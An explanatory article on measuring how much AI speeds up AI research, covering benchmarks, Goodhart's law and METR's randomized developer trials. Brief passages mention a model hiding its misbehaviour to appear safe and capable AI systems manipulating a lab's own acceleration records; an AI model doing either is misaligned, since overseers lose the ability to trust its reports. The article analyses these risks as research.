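# Hard-to-optimize measures of how much AI speeds up research and development

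## What does it mean for AI to speed up research, and why look beyond benchmarks?

AI research acceleration is the number of times faster research advances with AI than it would without it. A value of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a value of 2 means one year of research achieves what would otherwise have taken two. The measure can apply to any science, but most attempts to estimate it concern research on AI itself, because the companies that build AI systems also use them to build the next ones. That research includes thinking up hypotheses, designing experiments, writing code, keeping large training runs from crashing and working out what the results mean. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the worry about automating this research to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J.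 Good predicted that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion".

The pace of AI research matters even if one doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. Toner and colleagues argue that as AI takes over more of the research, people will understand and check less of it, and will have less time to notice and respond to each new ability. Safety work may also fall behind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that progress on safety is harder to measure than progress on capabilities, because a model that hides its misbehaviour can appear safe. Laws and institutions take years to adapt, however fast research moves. But faster research could also produce defences sooner, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether acceleration would do good or harm overall. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence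 explosion was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was. It could begin inside companies with few outward signs.

### From a capable model to a better one

Several steps lie between a capable model and faster progress, and the gain can be lost at any of them. The model has to be able to do research tasks. Staff have to give it those tasks, and their own work has to get faster as a result. The faster work has to produce more research results, and those results have to make the next models better. Different measures provide evidence about different steps.

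| Step | Measures that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The model can do research tasks | Public benchmarks, private test suites |
| Staff use it for their work | Records of AI use, time tracking |
| Individuals work faster | Randomized trials, staff surveys |
| The lab gets more research results | Counts of code changes and experiments |
| The next models are better | Compute efficiency, capability indices |

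A private test suite is a set of tasks that its owners keep from developers. In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for. Compute efficiency measures how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance, and a capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. Measures lower in the table reflect the pace of research more directly, but their changes are harder to attribute to AI, because more staff and more chips also improve models.

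The size of the gain depends on which step of research is measured. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. In all of Kwa's economic models, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) more than double a researcher's total output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

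Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backward along the chain, from the pace of progress to the people. In Cotra's model, a system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by algorithmic improvements that get more out of the same hardware. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, contributing three units a year, to double the total to four. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times, partly because AI may not account for the whole speed-up.

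Better algorithms in turn take both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the form that economists call Cobb-Douglas, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so doubling it takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises the nine to about 10 because the easy discoveries are made first, and calls the figure very uncertain. Doubling overall progress might therefore require each researcher to think, read and type about ten times faster, which would help more than having ten times the staff. On the same simple assumptions, staff who work three times as fast would raise algorithmic progress about 1.7 times and overall progress less than 1.4 times.

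### Automation without acceleration

AI research automation is the share of research work that AI systems carry out, regardless of how this affects the pace of research. Toner and colleagues instead apply the term to any use of AI that accelerates progress. Chan and colleagues mean the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process. Under that definition, AI can automate a lot of research without speeding it up nearly as much.

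Under Amdahl's law, an old result from computer science, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If AI takes on a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if coding takes 20 days of a 100-day project and AI writes all the code in half the time, the project still takes 90 days. The share of code written by AI would be 100%, but the project would go only about 11% faster.

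By the same formula, small increases in automation can raise the limit on research speed a lot when AI already does nearly all the work. If AI does 95% of the work instantly, research can go at most 20 times as fast as before, and at 99% the limit is 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab could automate nearly everything but still be held back by one human task, such as setting the research direction. If AI then took over that task too, research would speed up dramatically, although the automation figures would barely change. Toner and colleagues describe another possibility, in which research keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain central however much AI takes on.

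Google seems to be an example of a company where AI writes much of the code without greatly speeding up research overall. Half of its new code came from AI by early 2026, according to an Alphabet earnings call that Chan and colleagues cite. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, with some components becoming automated while humans stayed involved. That may have changed since. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported in late November that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. But "major factor" doesn't quantify the effect, and it is hard to tell whether the pace of research had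 changed in those weeks or only how Google described it.

Anthropic seems to be in a different position. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was moving around twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which, by Cotra's account, attributes most of the ongoing speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The comparison with a year earlier also doesn't quite measure acceleration as defined above, because AI was already providing some help then.

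### Working faster and producing more of value

Speed uplift is how many times longer the same tasks would take without AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable the work done in a given period is because of AI. In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) illustrates the difference with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it isn't important for the project.

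Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week. They spend 36 hours on experiments that AI does not speed up, and four hours using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours without it. The same tasks would have taken 76 hours without AI instead of 40, so the speed uplift is 1.9. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and spent those four hours on experiments too. If the dashboard is worth the same as four hours of experiments, AI has added no value, and the value uplift is 1.

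In a note on how people change their tasks once they have AI, METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for such jobs, which people do only because they take little effort with AI. The note also calculates how misleading speed can be, using the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). Each document or pull request takes an hour at first, and AI then halves the time for a pull request.

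- The old day's work, four documents and four pull requests, now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33.
- The new day's work, four documents and eight pull requests, would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5.
- Value uplift lies in between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it comes to 1.41.

If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the same three figures spread out to 1.67, 3 and 2.24. So the more AI shortens particular tasks, the worse a speed figure is as a guide to value. The ordering holds only for people who know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. In practice, people misjudge how much AI helps, and METR accepts that the order could then reverse.

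As expected, the 349 people in METR's survey, which ran from February to April 2026, reported a higher median uplift in speed (3) than in value (1.4 to 2, depending on the question). An earlier METR analysis is consistent with this. From records of work with the coding agent Claude Code, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff saved time by factors of roughly 1.5 to 13 on the tasks concerned, and treated those factors as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The pace of research depends on value uplift, which is much harder than speed uplift for people to estimate about their own work.

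### The trouble with public benchmarks

A public benchmark is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can run and try to improve on. In SWE-bench, a model has to resolve real issues from software projects on GitHub. MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and in PaperBench an agent tries to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Such tests are useful because they are standardized and other people can repeat them. A rising score can also give early warning, since models can do a task before people adopt them for it.

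The usual complaint about benchmarks is that high scores may not carry over to real work. Research has vague goals, takes a long time, requires coordination with colleagues and gives slow or confusing feedback, while benchmark designers favour tasks that they can specify cleanly and score cheaply. The tests also mostly measure AI working alone, whereas staff tend to work with it. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research from engineering, through experiments and ideas, up to strategy, and as of January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. If research direction is the bottleneck, a model could master every available test without removing it. Chan and colleagues conclude that scores can show that automation is getting closer, but perhaps not how far away it is.

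Another problem is that benchmark tasks from GitHub, Kaggle or published papers can end up in a model's training data, in which case the score partly reflects memory. Developers also have reasons to aim for a high score, since strong results help with marketing and recruiting, and they can leave weak results unreported. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target. More realistic tests do not easily solve these problems. Toner and colleagues note that the most feasible way to build one is to copy a real research environment, but such environments are either proprietary, and so unavailable to outsiders, or public, and so possibly in the training data already.

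The complaint that benchmark results may not carry over to real research seems more serious. Keeping tasks secret can keep them out of training data, but it doesn't make them more like the work done in a lab.

### The fourteen metrics of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues, based largely at the AI governance research institute GovAI, have made the broadest attempt to list alternatives. Their March 2026 paper proposes 14 metrics in four families. Several concern human oversight of AI at work. The metrics below are those that bear on automation or pace.

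- Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems. They include scores on AI research tasks, trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on such tasks, and gains in compute efficiency.
- Survey metrics rest on what researchers report, such as how they use AI, how much time it saves them and what part it plays in major decisions.
- An operational metric, time allocation, uses software to log how researchers divide their days between, say, writing code and reviewing AI output.
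- Organizational metrics come from company records: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of computing power among activities, computing's share of research spending, and the actions that AI systems may take without approval.

Chan and colleagues mark five of the 14 measures as relevant to AI progress: research-task scores, team trials, compute efficiency, staff views, and headcount together with the spread of performance. Only compute efficiency measures progress directly. If reaching a fixed score takes half as much computing power this year as last, efficiency has doubled, and we would expect large, sustained gains of this kind if AI were speeding up research. Scores, trials and surveys are mainly useful for comparisons, such as whether AI helps capabilities teams more than safety teams. The spread of performance is less direct evidence, but a widening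 gap between researchers could mean that AI tools greatly increase the output of those who use them well.

Even compute efficiency depends on a benchmark, because someone has to choose a test that fixes the level of performance. It also doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of better data or larger training runs. Time allocation and the division of computing power indicate automation, but both could change a lot while the pace of research stayed the same. The framework includes counts of code changes only as one possible proxy for a researcher's performance, so it helps little in judging whether faster work yields more research results.

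## What makes a measure hard to optimize?

People can optimize a measure by training a model on it, by managing an organization to raise it, or by choosing which results to publish. A measure that is hard to optimize by training may still be easy to optimize in the other two ways.

When developers train a model on a measure, they adjust the model to raise its score on that measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this can go wrong. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers take more words. If an automatic scorer gives longer answers higher scores, a model trained on those scores will write longer answers that are no better.

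People can game a measure that ranks them even if nobody would train a model on it, as some Amazon employees did. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, and early in 2026 it began tracking their use of tokens (the small pieces of text that an AI system reads or writes) on internal leaderboards. Some staff responded by having AI agents do unnecessary work. Amazon had told them that the figures would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were looking anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*). Amazon had scrapped the leaderboard by June (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*), and by October it was warning engineers not to treat token use as a target (Tech Times UK, 2026, *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing'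 as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring*).

Selective publication can mislead even if nobody trains on a measure or puts pressure on staff. Suppose AI makes no difference to speed and a company runs four honest randomized trials, each with a standard error of 20 percentage points. On average, the best of the four will show a speed-up of about 20%. If the company publishes only that one, readers will draw the wrong conclusion from a sound experiment. Companies may have reasons to hide results in either direction. Chan and colleagues note that a trial in which people working with AI far outperform AI alone could undermine the marketing of AI agents, while a trial in which AI alone does better could raise public fears about jobs or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

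### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart helped the Bank of England estimate how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for replacing direct limits on lending with changes in interest rates. Within a couple of years, the relationship broke down. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that similar estimates went wrong in most developed countries, and that they almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain the preferred indicator was broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, while the estimate for a narrower definition held up.

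Goodhart stated his law in a joking footnote for a 1975 conference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that a regularity observed in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, about measures that become targets, is a later paraphrase that *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) credits to Keith Hoskins.

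Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is broader than Goodhart's law. The more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it tracks. So the thing measured can get worse too. At Amazon, Goodhart's law implies that token counts would stop indicating useful work, and Campbell's law implies that some useful work would also not get done because people are busy using up tokens.

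### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the goal, which nobody can observe directly, from the measure that stands in for it. They describe four ways optimizing the measure can break the link between the two.

Regressional failure happens because selecting the highest readings also selects readings that are too high by chance. Suppose people's true uplift averages 2, and the measurement errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the true values do. Someone with a measured uplift of 4 will have a true uplift of 3 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to handle, since a careful analyst can adjust high readings downward in advance.

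The correction is harder when extreme errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than very large true values, a higher reading can go with a lower true value among the top readings. This could matter for uplift, because a few people report enormous gains. In METR's survey of technical workers, seven people gave answers of 10 or more to at least two questions about value uplift. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

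Whether this error counts as Goodhart's law is debatable. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that it is just an expected result of an imperfect correlation, whereas the law concerns things going unexpectedly wrong. For research acceleration, the label matters less than the habit of quoting the most impressive figure available, which is the one most likely to be too high.

Extremal failure happens when a measure moves outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Counts of merged code may have been a tolerable guide to output when engineers had to write each line themselves. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person is far larger than the differences people were used to, and it happened when agents could write code with little human effort. Manheim and Garrabrant describe cases where someone selects for high values of the measure, but the spread of AI could make code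 counts fail in the same way even if nobody were trying to raise them.

Causal failure arises when someone acts on a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales may predict births a year or so later, but a government that restricted them would not reduce births by much, because people can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Token use may be similar. Roytburg reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive. Even if that is right, the engineer may use so many tokens because they have a lot of good ideas to try, and a colleague with fewer ideas might spend as much and achieve little. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* reported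 in July 2026 that companies' AI costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

In adversarial failure, other people manipulate the measure to serve their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Amazon's staff did something similar with tokens. People can also push a measure down. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers might understate how much AI contributed to an important decision to protect their reputations. A company might prefer a low figure for acceleration if a high one would lead to new rules.

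AI systems could manipulate measures as well. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) does not cover this because its models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but it warns that later models might be able to. A model that does much of a lab's research could affect many of the records the lab uses to estimate its own speed.

### Why it is hard to train on a trial

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models towards a score. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when developers can easily produce many scored attempts. Several properties of a measure can make this training harder.

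- There may be no automatic grader. Software can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests. No software can tell how much sooner a research result arrived because of AI, so somebody has to estimate it.
- Readings may be slow and costly. METR points out that benchmarks are fairly expensive to build but can then be rerun cheaply. Trials need skilled participants every time, and they may become more expensive as AI improves, because the work that people have to do without it takes relatively more effort.
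- The tasks may change each time. A model then can't gain by memorizing answers from the last round. The drawback is that a change in the result may reflect different tasks.
- People may be part of what is measured. Their skill and habits affect the result along with the model, which makes the effect of a small change in the model hard to see. They can also judge quality. Manheim notes that programmers who rate each other's work won't reward code that is quick but sloppy, though they may reward colleagues who flatter them or look busy.
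- The tasks may be secret. Developers cannot train directly on tasks that they don't have. Manheim warns that secrecy wears off as people work out what is being tested, a particular problem for hidden tests that evaluators use repeatedly.

A randomized trial has most of these properties. Suppose researchers run one with 300 tasks, half of them without AI. After months of work, they have 300 completion times but only one estimate of the speed-up. They can't calculate the speed-up for a single task because they don't know how long it would have taken under the other condition. A developer could try to train on the completion times, but these depend heavily on how hard each task was and who did it, and 300 would be very few to learn from.

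A developer could still train on something easier to measure, such as coding tasks with automatic tests, and hope that the result of the next trial improves too. If it does, the trial may have measured a real gain in how useful the model is to people.

These obstacles do less to stop managers and staff. Manheim suggests choosing a measure after people have done the work, or weighting its parts at random, so that nobody knows exactly what to aim for. For example, an evaluator of AI research could decide at the end of a quarter which projects to examine. This would make gaming harder for staff, but whoever chooses the projects could report selectively by picking ones that give a convenient answer. Manheim's remedies include fixing a list of possible measures in advance and letting an uninvolved third party choose from it.

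### Distortion and pursuit

If a measure of research acceleration could rise only when research got faster, nobody could inflate it. A company could still make it a goal, but would have to speed up research to reach it.

A measure can have two problems, distortion and pursuit. Distortion means that the measure changes without a matching change in what it is supposed to measure. Pursuit means that people try to raise the measure, whether or not they distort it. Students can't memorize the answers to a secret exam, but if they know which subject it covers, they will study that subject. Manheim counts this as an advantage of secret metrics, because they can encourage people to work towards the real goal. But if a measure is meant to warn of a dangerous development, encouraging people to work towards that development could do harm.

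Critics of public benchmarks mostly seem to worry that leaked tasks, unreported results and unrealistic tests distort the scores. A better benchmark could fix most of these problems. But someone who thinks that faster AI research is itself dangerous might object even more to the better benchmark. A benchmark with realistic research problems and accurate, automatic grading would also be a very good training environment. Models trained on it could become better at research, and their scores would accurately reflect the improvement.

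Asking for measures that are hard to game isn't enough. A token leaderboard is easy to game, but trying to rank high on it probably does little to advance AI, because so much of the effort is wasted. An accurate, fast measure of research productivity would be more informative, but also more useful to a lab that wanted to speed up.

Leading AI companies already aim to automate AI research, so an outside measure may add little to their motivation. It could still help them find out which models, tools and ways of working are best. A cheap test that gives an answer overnight would help a lot with this. A lab could hardly learn which of fifty changes had worked from a trial that gives one uncertain number after several months. Slow and costly measures are therefore harder to use for pursuing faster research, as well as harder to train on, but the delay also makes them worse at giving early warning.

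Four questions follow for any measure of research acceleration:

- Can a developer train a model on it? This is easiest with a cheap automatic grader and tasks that the developer can obtain or imitate.
- Can staff or managers inflate it without making research faster? It also matters whether they can hold it down when a high figure would be unwelcome.
- Can somebody report it selectively? That depends on who holds the results and whether they promised to publish them before seeing them.
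- Does pursuing it speed up what it warns of? The risk is greatest when the measure is accurate and quick enough to guide day-to-day decisions in a lab.

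## What did the randomized trials of AI-assisted developers find?

The early randomized trials mostly found that AI made programmers faster. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic JavaScript web server, and those with an AI assistant finished 56% faster. In field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained more, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), which summarizes both studies.

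In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that such results apply to experienced people's everyday work. Writing a basic web server is not a typical task, and models have probably seen many similar ones in training. Field experiments use real work but tend to measure output by counting things like lines of code or pull requests. AI can make code longer without making it do more, and developers can split the same work into more pull requests. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a trial for METR that used real tasks, defined each task in advance and measured how long it took.

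### METR's trial in early 2025

Sixteen experienced developers took part between February and June 2025. They worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and they had contributed to those projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, with an average age of about ten years and more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The trial went as follows:

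1. Each developer listed real bug reports, feature requests and other jobs, and split up anything that would take more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
5. They reported how much time they had spent, including any changes after the review.

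On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which didn't always match actual use. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers used no AI in 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in about 6% of the tasks where it was banned.

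The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The measured speed uplift was 0.84, a slowdown, while the developers' estimate after the trial implies an uplift of 1.25, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

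Developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take still correlated with the actual times, with correlations of around 0.6. Becker and colleagues also found that AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings, and that the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. Developers seem to have had a fair idea of which tasks suited AI best, but to have been wrong about whether it saved them time overall.

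### How the slowdown was estimated

A simple comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%. But the tasks with AI happened to be a little harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the other group. Becker and colleagues allowed for this with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β* *A* + *δ* log *F* + *ε*

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is everything else that affected the time. The coefficient *β* is the difference in log time between tasks with and without AI that had the same forecast. The percentage change in time is e^*β* − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a *β* of about 0.17. Because the equation uses logarithms, a task that takes twice as long as forecast counts the same whether the forecast was ten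 minutes or two hours.

The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip that decided whether they got AI, so the flip could not have influenced the forecasts. Including the forecasts in the analysis therefore removes a lot of noise without biasing the result.

Several checks gave similar results. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. Because 27 tasks had not been through review when the trial ended, Becker and colleagues also recalculated the slowdown under two opposite assumptions. It was 14% if every unreviewed task where AI was not allowed needed another hour of work and those where it was allowed needed none, and 23% if the reverse was true. Among developers who finished every task they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%.

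Tasks with AI took longer at nearly every point of the distribution, from the quickest to the slowest, so a few very slow tasks did not produce the overall result. One participant, who maintains jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, had wondered whether the trial was unlucky. This developer did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. Two of the nine took more than four hours each, though one was forecast to take half an hour and the other an hour. Both might have taken even longer without AI. Across the trial, forecasts were too high for some tasks and too low for others, both with and without AI.

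### Why AI might have slowed people down

The slowdown is odd because developers who were allowed to use AI could always choose not to. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations (20 in the first version of the paper). They found evidence for five and against six, and the other ten were unclear. They warn against relying much on any single explanation because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

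Overoptimism is the explanation that deals with the puzzle most directly. If developers think that AI saves them time when it doesn't, they will go on using it. The other four help to explain why AI did so little for these people in particular:

- The developers knew their code very well. AI slowed them down more on kinds of task that they had done before and on tasks that they could do from memory.
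- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI sometimes edited parts of the code that had nothing to do with the task.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to what it wrote. They spent about 9% of their time on tasks with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- Much of what the developers knew about their projects was not written down anywhere, so the AI had no access to it.

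The jsdom maintainer's experience fits this list. The AI wrote tests that didn't follow the conventions in neighbouring files. It tried to implement web standards from outdated memory instead of reading the current text, and it got stuck on chores like sorting file names. The maintainer found some repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, but doubted they went any faster.

After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain why developers misjudged their speed. Becker and colleagues are unsure whether a preference for ease contributed to the slowdown, because other developers noticed no difference in effort.

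The paper mostly rules out problems with the experiment as explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still slowed down by 24%, so unfamiliarity with Cursor probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Cheating was rare. The models were among the best available at the time, at least for the February and March work that made up most of the trial.

### Objections to the 2025 result

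Sixteen developers is a small sample for generalizing to other developers. The number of tasks matters more for estimating the effect on these sixteen, since each of them worked both with and without AI. Becker and colleagues tried an alternative calculation that also allows for chance in which developers took part, and it gave a somewhat wider interval.

A re-analysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what repeat trials might find if the effect of AI varied between them as much as effects vary between trials in medicine and economics. Even with no progress in AI, the results could range from developers taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more, though an average slowdown would still be more likely than not (66% to 79%). The width of that range depends on the assumption borrowed from other fields, but it is still a good reason not to assume that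 the 19% slowdown applies to programmers in general.

A second objection is that hardly any developers know their code as well as these did. Becker and colleagues agree, and say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. To the extent that AI researchers write new code for each experiment, a trial of people maintaining ten-year-old projects is a poor guide to their work. The trial is more relevant to engineers who maintain a lab's large, established systems.

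Other critics think the developers had not learned to use the tools properly. Nearly all had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor. If inexperience had caused the slowdown, we would expect it to shrink with practice. It didn't shrink noticeably when Becker and colleagues excluded up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks, and developers who already knew Cursor were slowed about as much as the rest.

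The best evidence for the objection came from the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, however, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Counting both, the speed-up among the most experienced users falls to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to settle the matter, and the trial can't rule out that much longer practice would have helped.

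### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Some of the new projects were smaller and less mature than those in the first trial. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, with a warning that they were unreliable. A minus sign in the table means that tasks took less time with AI. The last column converts the estimates to speed uplifts.

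| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

People have misread these figures in both directions. METR's announcement refers to "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown if taken literally. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the returning developers as essentially unchanged, when it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects posts that made the opposite mistake of presenting an 18% productivity boost as an established finding. Both new intervals include zero, so the data would be compatible with AI having no effect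 even if there were no other problems.

The evidence that AI's effect on the developers had changed since the first trial is somewhat better. The intervals for the original group and for its returning members overlap only between +2% and +9%. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, and we don't know what their results would have been in the second trial.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

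By late 2025, a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they had chosen themselves. One participant in the first trial had already said afterwards that they probably wouldn't take part again for that reason. The second trial was therefore missing the people who expected the most from AI. If they were right about how much it helped them, the trial underestimates the average speed-up. The lower pay probably deterred more people, and the trial can't separate that from the effect of better tools.

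In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Such choices can hide almost the whole effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Four would each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, and the other six would take two hours either way. All ten would take 92 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speed uplift of 4.6. If the developer submits only the six, the trial will find an uplift of 1. The developer leaves out the other four to avoid a 50% chance of 20 hours of tedious work on each, not to influence the result.

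METR's first trial found that developers could tell roughly which tasks suited AI best. That supports METR's view that the held-back tasks would have shown larger speed-ups than the rest, although it doesn't tell us how much larger. The same trial also found that developers' expectations of AI were badly wrong, so the missing people and tasks might not have gained much either.

Holding a task back happens before the coin flip. The comparison is then still fair for the tasks that remain, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work. Some other problems arose after the coin flip, and these could bias the comparison itself:

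- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the jobs that were slowest by hand, the remaining tasks without AI look too quick, and the trial underestimates the speed-up.
- Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Someone who counts all the waiting time will make AI look too slow. Someone who counts only the minutes spent writing instructions may leave out real work and make AI look too fast.
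- The finished work sometimes differed. With AI, a developer might write more documentation and tests, in which case the time saved understates the benefit. If the code is worse, the time saved overstates it.

Some participants also said that agents had changed the kinds of tasks they took on, so the time saved may again be a poor measure of value uplift.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. That seems plausible, since the two largest problems both make speed-ups look smaller, but errors in recorded time could bias the estimates in either direction. METR also thinks the bias is limited because most developers and tasks were not affected, though the missing people include the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most interesting. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called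 its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

The estimate depended on which tasks developers were willing to submit, and it became less trustworthy as the tools became more popular. A measure that is hard to train AI systems against can still have this weakness.

### How much could the missing tasks matter?

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to look for groups with larger gains. Across the whole sample, AI cut task time by 6%. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast saving at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. In a model that allowed the effect to vary between developers, the largest estimated reduction for any developer was 25%.

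TFD then made a rough adjustment for the missing people and tasks. The calculation assumes that half of each are missing and that they resemble the high end of what the trial observed:

- The tasks with large forecast savings did better by about 7 percentage points, so TFD gives the missing tasks a cut of 13% instead of 6%. Averaging the two gives 9.5%.
- The same step for the developer with the largest cut gives an average of 25% and 32%, or 28.5%.
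- The average of these two results is about 19%. TFD, working from unrounded figures, reports 20%.

A 20% cut in time is a speed uplift of 1.25, which is still modest. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, and does not present 20% as a best guess. But 20% isn't an upper limit either, because the adjustment can only draw on tasks that people submitted. A job that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it is a 90% cut, far more than the adjustment allows for. The re-analysis found no sign of dramatic gains for any large group in the trial's tasks. If such gains existed, they were mostly in the work that developers kept out of the trial.

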